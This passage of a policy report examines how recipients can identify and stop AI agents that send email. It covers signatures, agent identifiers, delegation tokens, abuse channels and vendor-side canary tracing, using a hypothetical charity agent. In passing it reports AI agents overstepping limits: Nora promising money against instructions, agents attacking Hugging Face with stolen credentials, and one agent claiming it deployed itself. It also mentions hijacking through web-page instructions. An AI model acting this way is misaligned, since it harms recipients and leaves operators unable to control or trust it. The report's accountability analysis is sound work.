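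Honest changes in transit, such as a mailing list adding a footer, can also break a message's DKIM signature. Under DKIM2, the list would record how to undo its changes, so a receiving system could rebuild the earlier version and check the original signature. The list could declare that the original text could not be restored, but it would always have to record how to reverse changes to signed headers. If an agent like Morrow sent a mailing list a post with an Agent-of line, subscribers' mail systems could tell whether the line was in the original post or the list had added it.

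A message would count as fully verified only if its From address matched the signing domain, whether or not the domain's owner had published a DMARC policy. A message with more than one From address could never qualify, which would give Eastmere another reason not to list both itself and Nora on the From line.

DKIM2 is still a working draft, and version 09 appeared on 1 November 2026. Mail providers could still accept messages that failed its checks. DKIM2 would not validate display names or help Jo Marsh, whose webmail address would still not align with Quillhost's signature. Clayton and colleagues note that a signing domain may belong to an author, an employer, a delivery company or a mailing list. A complete and valid chain of signatures could therefore lead back to Quillhost without identifying the customer who set Nora's task.

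## Proposals for identifying individual agents

Email authentication can tie Nora's message to Quillhost's domain, but many other agents may write from the same domain. An agent identifier is a lasting reference to one agent that others can look up or verify. Most proposals for these identifiers come from work on login systems and assume that an agent is asking for access to a website or database, which can refuse agents that don't identify themselves. Email reaches Hale's inbox without her approval, so any checking would fall mainly to her mail provider.

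### What an identifier would contain

Several later proposals build on *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the example of aircraft tail numbers. A tail number identifies one aircraft, such as a particular Boeing 747, and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. An ID for an AI system would similarly have an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string for one instance, such as one user's chat session. The attributes are information about that instance, which the ID either contains or links to.

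Nora's identifier might be "osier-4:7f3a92". Every agent running on that version of Osier would share the part before the colon, and only Nora would have the part after it. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes for an ID: documentation of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. They think identifying the user may be appropriate only when the stakes are high. Hale's mail provider could therefore use a basic ID to find out which agent wrote to her without learning that it worked for Eastmere Tool Library.

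An ID is only useful if others can verify it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, which encrypted connections guard against, or invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, which digital signatures guard against. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Preventing this requires a verifiable link between the ID and the particular message. The link is especially important for email because anyone who received Nora's message could copy its ID into another one.

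Even a verifiable ID can be wrong. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original documentation, so an ID linking to that document would have been genuine but out of date.

### Linking the agent to a legal person

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means confirming the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. An agent may need links to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both.

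A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and disclose it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Otherwise, it might confirm only that a real person is responsible. Quillhost could do this for Jo Marsh, the staff member who set Nora's task. But Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to ask the intermediary for help, and on what grounds. If it responded only to courts, it would be little use to someone who just wanted the emails to stop.

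### A signed and limited grant

Identity binding shows whose agent Nora is, but not what Eastmere has allowed it to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that covers both. It extends OpenID Connect, a widely used system that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. For Nora, it would work like this:

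1. Marsh logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for accounts. The provider issues a signed ID token, a small data file with information about Marsh, just as it would for an ordinary login.
2. Marsh registers Nora with the provider. An agent-ID token records Nora's identifier and perhaps its model, abilities and limitations. Quillhost could do this automatically when it creates the agent.
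3. Marsh signs a delegation token that refers to both of the other tokens. It describes what Nora may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether Marsh has withdrawn it.
4. Nora presents the tokens to a service, which checks them with the provider before granting access.

The credential lets the service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. It provides what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from the agent's acts to a human principal.

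*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a more compact version in which one access token names both the user and the agent. Agents now often act under the user's identity alone, and services' logs may not distinguish between the two. For the email that ChatGPT allegedly sent to the FBI, such a token could have given the mail provider a record of whether the user or the agent sent it. The FBI would have learned this only if the provider had told it.

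### What Hale could verify

If Nora's email carried such a credential and Hale's mail program could read it, the program could show Hale that an agent wrote the email, that Marsh's account had authorised the agent, and that the permission was still valid. It could also show the limits of the permission, such as "may ask people near Eastmere for hand tools until 31 March".

How much she learned about the charity would depend on which account Marsh had used to log in. If he had used an address at Eastmere's established domain, the credential would be good evidence that someone at Eastmere set the task. If he had used a personal webmail account, the credential would show only that the account's holder set the task, and a swindler could get a valid credential the same way.

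The credential would also have to be tied to this particular email. South and colleagues designed the tokens for services that check them during a live request. If Quillhost pasted them into a message, the recipient or anyone who handled it could copy them. It would be safer for Nora to sign the text, the date and Hale's address with a key named in the agent-ID token. Neither paper specifies a format for this.

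Showing Hale the limits on Nora's authority could weaken Hale's claim to the $60 that Nora promised against Eastmere's instructions. If the email had clearly displayed "may not promise payment", Hale would struggle to argue that she reasonably believed Nora had authority to promise the money. A court might decide differently if the limit appeared only in data that Hale's mail program did not display.

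### Who would issue the identifier

An identifier is only as informative as its issuer's knowledge, and each possible issuer knows something different about Nora.

| Issuer | What it could confirm | Main limitation for Hale |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor (Osier Labs) | The model, if it hosts it, and the account that pays for it | The account may belong to Quillhost, and the vendor doesn't see what Nora sends |
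| Platform (Quillhost) | The agent, its mailbox and the customer | She has to trust a company she may never have heard of |
| Operator (Eastmere) | That the charity authorised Nora | A swindler can vouch for its own agent, so she needs to know the charity's real domain |
| Public registry | That an entry exists and is still valid | Someone has to check the entries and keep them up to date |
| EU digital wallet | The identity of a person such as Marsh | It does not distinguish Nora from other agents |
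| The agent's own key | That the same key signed two messages | The key doesn't reveal who controls it |

A combination would work better than any one of these. Quillhost could vouch for the agent, and Eastmere could use its own domain to vouch for the task. Hale would then not need to rely on Osier Labs.

The digital wallets mentioned in the Article 50 guidelines would only partly help. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the EU designed its wallet system for citizens, not agents. Marsh could use a wallet as proof of identity when opening an account at Quillhost, but another credential would still have to link Marsh to Nora.

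#### Identifiers without a central issuer

The last row of the table describes a decentralised identifier, or DID, which its holder creates from a cryptographic key without a company's permission. A public record, often on a blockchain, lets others find the matching public key and check the holder's signatures.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that central issuers work better for people than for agents, because agents can multiply and disappear at machine speed across platforms that do not trust one another. Their design combines a DID with a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour and a signed delegation from a human. The earlier design in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) also uses DIDs and adds a naming service for finding agents.

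For Hale, the delegation matters most because only it leads to a responsible person. Ramil and colleagues would let that person use an existing login or another DID. If Marsh also had only a self-created identifier, Hale would have two verified keys but still not know whom to contact. A central provider is easier to ask for help, but it is also a single place where records can leak. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for builders, with decentralised identifiers offering autonomy and resilience but requiring more complex software and coordination.

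### Hard cases

#### Copies

Suppose Quillhost makes 50 copies of Nora to write to 50 woodworkers at once. Under Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal, an agent that someone saves and reloads would keep its ID. If its history splits into two branches that no longer affect each other, each branch would get a new ID with a link to the original.

This works only if the company running the agents can detect the copying. A user can avoid the link by pasting the old conversation into a new session. Otsuka and colleagues add that nobody can ensure that only one instance uses an identity unless the identity is tied to particular hardware. Several copies that share a key look like one agent to an outsider.

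An ID for a single copy may also be too narrow for someone with a complaint. If Quillhost recorded Hale's refusal against only one copy of Nora, another copy could write to Hale the next day. The refusal should apply to every agent working for Eastmere, which requires linking each agent's ID to its operator. That link would also help against an operator who registers hundreds of agents under separate valid IDs to make them look unrelated.

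#### Sub-agents

Agents can create other agents and give them part of a task. Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent sets up several others, on different companies' systems, to make scam phone calls. Each sub-agent's ID leads back to the original agent, so investigators can find the user behind all of them. Police could also trace internet addresses, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs might only save time.

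The sub-agents also need limited permissions. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the login standard, would require services to check the whole chain of delegation and ensure that no agent grants more permission than it received. If Marsh allowed Nora to send 50 emails, Nora could let a helper send 10, but the helper could not allow another agent to send 20.

South compares two ways to narrow permissions. An agent can request a more limited token from a central server, which makes cancellation easier but slows the work. With other kinds of token, an agent can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Marsh might then cancel Nora's permission while a helper's token kept working. Services could send one another cancellation notices, but South regards prompt cancellation across a whole chain as largely unsolved. A limit on the number of uses would at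 least reduce the damage, because a helper limited to ten emails would have to stop after the tenth even if the notice never reached it.

#### A different model under the same name

Under the 2024 proposal, the system part of an ID should change when the underlying model changes, so others could see model switches like those MJ Rathbun's operator made. This works only if whoever runs the agent reports the change honestly.

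Ramil and colleagues want to detect when an agent builds up a good reputation with one model and then secretly replaces it with a malicious one. Their design compares the agent's behaviour with what its declared model should do. However, Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so its behaviour offers no stable reference for this comparison. A crude substitution might be detectable over many actions, but a single email would probably reveal very little.

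An undisclosed switch to another model matters to a business that relies on an agent's safety tests. It matters less to Hale, because Eastmere would still be the right place to complain if Marsh replaced Osier.

#### Agents that run for minutes

Some agents finish a task and disappear within minutes. In the 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST, asks whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as its task.

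Short-lived credentials already exist for ordinary software. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, issues certificates that expire quickly, which limits what a thief can do with one. But Hale might open Nora's message three days after it was sent, when the agent is no longer running and its certificate has expired. Hale's mail provider could check the certificate on arrival and store the result, and Quillhost could keep a record linking the expired identifier to Eastmere. Chan and colleagues suggest that the right storage period may vary by field, as it does for financial records.

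### Objections and replies

#### Surveillance of operators

An identifier that stays the same everywhere could let outsiders build a profile of an agent's operator. Chan and colleagues compare this with the cookies that track people across websites, and warn that a government could force a company to reveal who uses particular agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, they add that attackers could use leaked activity records to pick out valuable targets.

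South responds by proposing selective disclosure, which uses cryptography to let an agent prove one fact without revealing the rest. Nora could prove, without naming Marsh, that a verified charity had authorised it. South acknowledges that these methods are still difficult to fit into existing standards and legal requirements.

Another possible safeguard is to show each recipient a different identifier, so that recipients could not combine their records. But this would hide patterns of abuse like the one Koebler found by searching an inbox for "iLands". If Quillhost alone could connect the identifiers, recipients would depend on it to notice that one customer was bothering hundreds of people.

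These measures reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it, because an intermediary still holds records that someone could steal or demand. A rule that every agent must publicly name its operator would go too far, especially because of the danger to whistleblowers. A working contact address, perhaps in an Agent-of header, would often be enough for Hale.

#### Lock-in

If Quillhost issued Nora's identifier in its own format, Eastmere might lose the identifier and the good record attached to it by moving to another platform. South warns that agents could end up needing dozens of identities because vendors' systems do not work together. Common standards and federation, in which organisations accept one another's credentials, would address this. They help only if vendors adopt them, and a platform has some reason not to if incompatibility helps it keep customers.

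#### Agents that people host themselves

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no vendor or platform to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues recognise that strict requirements could shut such people out or push them towards large companies. They suggest an automated ID issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. They also recommend that services keep admitting agents without IDs, though perhaps with limits on how much they can do.

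An automated service would solve the access problem more easily than the accountability problem. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a domain, but it doesn't check whether the applicant is honest or easy to find. An equivalent for agents could give a valid identifier to a hobbyist or a swindler within seconds.

#### Bad actors who leave the identifier out

These proposals do not force a malicious operator to identify its agent. The operator could also borrow or steal somebody else's identifier, which could lead to false accusations. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. To address missing IDs, they propose that services require them. A telephone company, for example, could require an ID before letting an agent make calls.

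Identifier requirements are harder to enforce for email. A mail provider can ask a declared agent for an identifier, but an undeclared agent may look like a person or an ordinary mailing program. Stricter limits on all unidentified bulk mail would catch some of these agents, along with some legitimate senders. Identifiers are therefore likely to work best for operators who are honest but careless, as the AI Village team seems to have been.

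Certification can attract dishonest operators. Chan and colleagues cite evidence from 2009 that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe were less trustworthy than those without one. If mail programs displayed a "verified agent" mark, scammers would have a strong reason to obtain it, and Hale might assume that a sender whose identity had been verified was also honest.

### What is in use and what is still on paper

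The existing tools mostly work within one organisation. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production, but it identifies the running program without showing who authorised its actions. OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's calendar without their password, handles simple delegation from a user to one agent. According to South, by October 2025 Microsoft, Okta and others were rolling out products to register and manage companies' agents, but the products worked poorly with one another.

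Adoption was limited even inside companies. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. Such a key shows which group of programs made a request, but not which agent.

Web Bot Auth is closer to the channel for declared bots that Tenner wanted. An agent's platform cryptographically signs the agent's web requests, so a site can recognise the platform regardless of network address. South reports that Browserbase, which supplies infrastructure for agents, was working on it with the web companies Cloudflare and Vercel. Web Bot Auth could help with some of the blocks Tenner met, but it does not cover email or identify the operator.

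The 2024 instance IDs, the three-token credential and the design by Ramil and colleagues are still research proposals. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed standard lets a service verify a long chain of sub-agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), also lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

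NIST is still deciding what to build. Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST's February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that a demonstration project is planned. NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence") offers a summary of the comments and still invites more, but the centre has not yet published a draft project description. The centre's questions concern agents inside a business, so even a successful demonstration might not cover a charity's agent writing to a stranger.

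The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply OAuth and existing software identity standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Its authors include employees of OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. By September, the IETF's working group on software identity had adopted the draft. It is not yet a standard, and important security sections were unfinished when Otsuka and colleagues assessed it in April.

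The group responsible for OAuth has also been discussing agents, but Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion does not mean acceptance. A separate draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), would connect records of what a user intended, whom the user authorised and what the agent did. A session on auditing at the IETF's November meeting covered the same subject. After that meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why people want to identify agents at all, and what identifying them would mean for those the agents represent.

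## How a complaint reaches someone who can stop the agent

A signature or an identifier helps Ruth Hale only if it leads her to someone who can stop the agent. Suppose she replies to Nora that she has no tools to give away, and three more emails arrive that week. She wants the emails to stop and would like the agent to leave the rest of her guild alone too.

In each version below, the email comes from a mailbox at quillhost.example that only Nora reads. Jo Marsh at Eastmere Tool Library set the task. Osier Labs hosts the model, and Quillhost pays for the model calls through its own account.

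### Replies that no person reads

Hale's obvious option is to reply again, but the reply goes to Nora. The agent might take her off its list, or it might apologise and then lose her request when its software condenses the conversation, as Morrow lost the instruction to identify itself. Nobody at Eastmere or Quillhost would know which had happened.

Asking the agent who runs it can work. Danjou learned about Elif's operator that way, but MJ Rathbun answered that it had deployed itself.

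A complaint sent to a no-reply address, like the one in Claude Code's commit messages, also reaches no one. If Hale's message bounces, she at least knows to try elsewhere. A courteous answer from Nora could delay her longer, because she might think a person had dealt with her complaint.

### The same complaint under four signatures

The paths are easiest to compare by counting everything that somebody has to do before the agent stops.

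With the combined signature, a complaint takes three steps to stop the agent. Hale looks up the charity's number and rings, whoever answers tells Marsh, and Marsh withdraws the task. If the email carries only the charity's name, there is a fourth step, because the person who answers will probably first ask which volunteer wrote to Hale and have to find out that none did.

Hale can't tell from the name "Nora Bell" whom to ring. She has to notice the domain in the address and work out that Quillhost supplies the mailbox. She can then write to Quillhost, whose staff can look up the mailbox and pause the agent. This also takes three steps, but many people would not think to look at the domain.

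A complaint takes the longest path when the message carries the vendor's name. Hale fills in Osier Labs' report form. Osier Labs has to accept a complaint about a message it did not send, search its logs for the matching model call, and forward the complaint to Quillhost, which holds the account. Quillhost then finds the agent and pauses it.

| Signature | Steps | Who reads the complaint first | What that party can see | Can it stop the agent? |
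|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, an AI agent run by Eastmere Tool Library | 3 | The charity | The task, and probably the emails sent | Yes, by withdrawing the task |
| Eastmere Tool Library | 4 | The charity | The same | Yes, once it realises that an agent wrote the email |
| Nora Bell | 3, if Hale recognises the platform | Quillhost | The mailbox, its emails and the customer | Yes, by pausing the agent |
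| Osier, an AI model from Osier Labs | 5 | Osier Labs | The model calls and Quillhost's account | Only by cutting off Quillhost, which could stop other customers' agents too |

Hale can complain to Quillhost whichever signature the email carries, because the domain is always the same. The signature mainly affects where she tries first, and if it is the vendor's name, she would start with the company least involved in sending the email. If Quillhost ran its own copy of an open-weight Osier, her complaint would get no further than the vendor.

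The ranking also assumes that Eastmere is honest. If the operator wanted to pester people, ringing the operator would achieve nothing, and Quillhost would be the best place to start.

### Channels that already exist

#### Abuse addresses

RFC 2142, a standard from 1997, reserves certain mailbox names so that outsiders can guess them. It assigns "abuse" to "inappropriate public behaviour" and "postmaster" to problems with mail delivery. The operations addresses, including "abuse", exist to help "customers, providers and others", so Hale can write to abuse@quillhost.example without being a customer.

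On a mailing list for network operators, Bellovin quoted the same standard's rule that a provider's abuse address must work at its main domain, even if the customer who caused the complaint uses a subdomain. If Nora wrote from eastmere.quillhost.example, Hale could still use the abuse address at quillhost.example.

A working address does not guarantee that anyone will act on the complaint. It is also less useful when the operator owns the domain, because a small charity may never have set up an abuse mailbox, and a scammer would receive the complaints about their own scam.

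#### The spam button

When Hale marks an email as spam, her mail provider may send a report to whoever has registered to receive complaints about that sender. RFC 5965, a standard from 2010, sets the format. A report has a short explanation for people, structured data for software (including a category such as "abuse" or "fraud"), and a copy of the message or its headers.

Hale could report Nora's email with one click, without knowing who anyone involved is, and the report would most likely go to Quillhost. However, it would not include Hale's account of what happened. Some providers also remove the complainant's address, so Quillhost might learn that Nora was annoying people but not that Hale was one of them.

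Spam reports can still push a platform to act. If many recipients complain, mail providers may start filtering everything from Quillhost's domain, which would give Quillhost a commercial reason to deal with the customer responsible.

#### Unsubscribe links

An unsubscribe link can be in the body of an email or in a header that the mail program displays as a button. If Quillhost processes the request itself, the agent cannot lose or misread it. Quillhost can also let a recipient refuse mail from all its agents at once, as iLands now does.

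Unsubscribing would stop the emails to Hale, but Nora could keep writing to the other members of her guild. Only a complaint to a person is likely to make anyone reconsider the task.

#### Domain and hosting contacts

A public lookup shows which company registered a domain, and usually gives that company's abuse contact but hides the domain owner's details. Looking up the IP address in an email's headers can identify the company hosting the mail server.

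These companies are useful against a swindler who controls a whole domain. They would probably do little about a charity's repeated requests for chisels, since their abuse teams mostly deal with phishing, malicious software and attacks. If the registrar did suspend quillhost.example, it would cut off all of Quillhost's customers.

None of these channels depends on an honest signature. An Agent-of header would add a direct contact for the operator, if Hale's mail program displayed the header and somebody read the mail sent to that contact.

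### What vendors accept from outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI both take reports from people who are not their customers, but neither has a category for an unwanted email from an agent.

Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* invites members of the public to report content that a user has shared publicly or that they "receive in a Claude output". Someone who got an email written by Claude could argue that the email was such an output. But the form is for getting content removed or restricted, and removing a conversation from Anthropic's site would not stop an agent. Anthropic also takes reports of safety problems by email, but it asks for enough detail to reproduce them, which a recipient who has never seen the agent's instructions can't provide.

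OpenAI lists conversations, shared links, responses, customised versions of ChatGPT, advertisements and forum posts as content people can report. People can report a shared conversation without signing in, according to *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. OpenAI's general form, *Report Content*, requests web addresses where available, but an email in Hale's inbox has none. OpenAI keeps the report confidential and notifies the content's owner if it takes action.

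People in the EU can also report illegal content through a form linked from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The form is better suited to threats or fraud than to a polite but persistent request for tools, which probably isn't illegal content under that law.

Copyright owners have a clearer way to complain about a user, by web form or by post. Anthropic's *I think a user is infringing my copyright or other intellectual property* mentions suspending or closing the accounts of repeat infringers, so vendors are already prepared to act against an account because of an outsider's complaint.

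The copyright process would need changes before it suited people an agent had harassed. OpenAI's *Copyright disputes* warns that the company may give the complainant's name and email address to the person who posted the material, who may then contact the complainant. Someone in Scott Shambaugh's position might reasonably not want that.

### Two halves of the evidence

Even if a vendor accepted Hale's complaint, it would still have to find the right account. The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to match a victim's evidence with a vendor's, even when both are technology companies.

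Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and knew that an autonomous agent was responsible. But according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model the agent used or whether a vendor hosted that model.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the vendor's side. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to unusual activity in one of its evaluations. Nothing at that point suggested a link to Hugging Face.

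On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible.

The two companies had been in contact for three days before they noticed the same details in both sets of records and realised they might be investigating the same incident. Hale has no security team, and her complaint might contain nothing that a vendor could search for.

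OpenAI was also both vendor and operator, so once it recognised its own agents there was no customer to trace.

### Planting a detail that both sides can find

Chocron and colleagues propose to create a matching detail deliberately. They call it a "canary", and the simplest kind is a distinctive string of characters. For Nora, the trace would work like this:

1. Hale reports the emails to an authority that vendors have agreed in advance to deal with, such as a law enforcement agency.
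2. The authority arranges for Nora to receive a reply containing a string such as "KX7-4419-PLANE", and records the time.
3. Nora's software sends the reply to the model, so the string enters the vendor's log.
4. The authority asks the participating vendors to search the sessions that were active around that time.
5. The vendor that finds the string identifies the account. It can deal with the account holder itself, or give the account details to the authority where the law permits.

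A passage from a message the agent has already read can serve as the canary if it is long enough to be unique within the time window, so the authority may not need to write anything new. Hale's first reply might be enough if the vendor still had the log. The vendor could presumably also search for a sentence from the email she received, since its model wrote it, but the experiments tested only text that agents read.

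When an agent doesn't accept replies, the authority would have to guess where it will go next, put the string there, and record when the agent reads it. The guild's web page would be a reasonable guess for Nora. The researchers tested this only approximately, using web pages they controlled.

A canary can also be a pattern of meaning, such as a way of speaking or a style of page layout. The vendor runs software that looks for several of these patterns and reports a match when a session contains enough of them.

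### How well the trace worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. The first used generated chats and forum threads, based on 21 harmless scenarios, such as customer support, and 21 malicious ones, such as scams. The second used 10,000 English web pages. The third used an agent working through 15 security exercises, each with a hidden answer. The table shows results for agents whose operators were not trying to avoid being traced.

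| Setting | What the researchers planted | Matches required | Marked sessions or pages found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | One distinctive string | 1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |
| Chats | 20 patterns of speech or behaviour | 7 | About 100% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 layout patterns | 3 | Nearly 100% | None among about 7,000 pages |
| Security exercises, 45 runs | 5 layout patterns | 1 | 100% | Nearly 0% |

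The exact string is the most relevant to Hale, because an operator like Eastmere has no reason to interfere with incoming mail. But some agents simplify what they read before passing it to the model, which can remove the string. In the web tests, strings in a page's visible text survived ordinary automatic cleaning about 99% of the time. When a language model extracted the important content instead, an invented book number survived 84.5% of the time and a session code 62.1%. A string in a hidden form field survived only 1.5% of the time. A canary for an agent that summarises its mail should therefore look like something worth keeping, such as a case number.

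Even low false-match rates for patterns can produce many false matches at a vendor's scale. If a million sessions were active in the time window, a rate of 1% would produce 10,000. Finding no false matches among 7,000 pages is still statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.04%, or about 400 per million sessions. A vendor can require more matches, at the risk of missing the right session. A long random string largely avoids the problem because it is very unlikely to appear in another session by chance.

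If several sessions match, Chocron and colleagues would have the vendor rank them and give its abuse team a short list to review. They do not want vendors to suspend accounts automatically.

The researchers also measured how long it takes to search for a string in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 web documents. Search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching tokens, the numbered pieces of text that models process, took about half as long as searching individual characters. According to the researchers, vendors already store text as tokens, so they could use the faster method without converting their logs.

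The work a search takes depends on the number of sessions active in the window, not the size of the whole log. A large vendor would have far more than 13,000 sessions to search, but it could divide them among many machines. Searching for patterns takes more preparation because the vendor has to keep recent text, or the model's internal data about it, ready for the software that recognises the patterns.

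Operators can try to remove canaries before the model sees them. The researchers found that this makes tracing less reliable but can also make the agent worse at its task.

These results show that the search can work in principle. The researchers played every part themselves, including the vendor's, and used only a few families of models. They did not test the method on a vendor's real logs or on live email.

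### Where the trace stops

The method works only if a company hosts the model and keeps a log. That covers open-weight models hosted by a company, but not those run at home. The company also has to cooperate with requests, search honestly and not tip off the operator.

Hale could not start a trace herself because Chocron and colleagues restrict requests to registered authorities, to limit the number of searches and prevent abuse. A fraud agency might well decide that four emails about chisels were not worth its time.

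A vendor's name on the message could save the authority some work, because it could start with Osier Labs for a message from "Osier" but would have to ask every participating vendor about one from "Nora Bell". The authority could not rely on the name alone, because an operator can type any model's name or switch models later.

Finding the account may not identify the operator. In Nora's case, the log leads only to Quillhost. A customer may have given false details, or a third party may have hijacked the agent through instructions on a web page. If the agent was hijacked, the account holder can stop it but may not be to blame for what it did.

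### The vendor as a last resort

The case for involving the vendor is strongest when nobody else can or will act, as with MJ Rathbun. The agent read and answered comments on GitHub, so an authority could have put a string in one of them. The operator switched between vendors, but this would not have prevented a trace, because one logged call containing the string would have led to an account.

Vendors could receive too many complaints about ordinary nuisance mail. If one in ten of the 27,000 iLands agents prompted a single complaint to a vendor, the vendor would have to read 2,700 reports about a problem that iLands could address by changing its sending limits.

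People could also file false reports. A trace would work just as well on an innocent agent as on a harmful one, so a company might use it to disrupt a rival or unmask a critic. Anthropic already reserves the right to stop processing reports from people who often submit clearly unfounded ones. Registered authorities would filter out many bad requests but slow the process, and a government agency might itself try to unmask a critic.

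Vendors also suspend people by mistake. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans. These figures cover bans of all kinds, so they don't measure how accurate decisions based on outsiders' complaints would be, but they show that a vendor acting on complaints would need staff to hear appeals. A mistaken suspension would do much more harm if the account belonged to a platform with thousands of customers.

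Loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to avoid. The search covers everyone who was using the vendor's models at the time, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with the complaint. A reviewer searching for patterns may see strangers' private conversations, although a search for an exact string can return only the session that contains it. Keeping logs for longer would help recipients who complain late, but it would also leave more data for a thief to steal or a government to demand.

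These drawbacks are good reasons to try the operator and the platform first, but they do not justify leaving the vendor out. Most of them arise from searching logs widely, revealing identities or closing accounts, and Hale's complaint may require none of these. If Osier Labs could match an exact sentence to Quillhost's account, it could forward her complaint without telling her whose account it was. Quillhost could then pause Nora and ask Marsh what had gone wrong. Osier Labs would need to suspend an account only if the account holder ignored the complaint or if waiting for an answer would put someone at risk.
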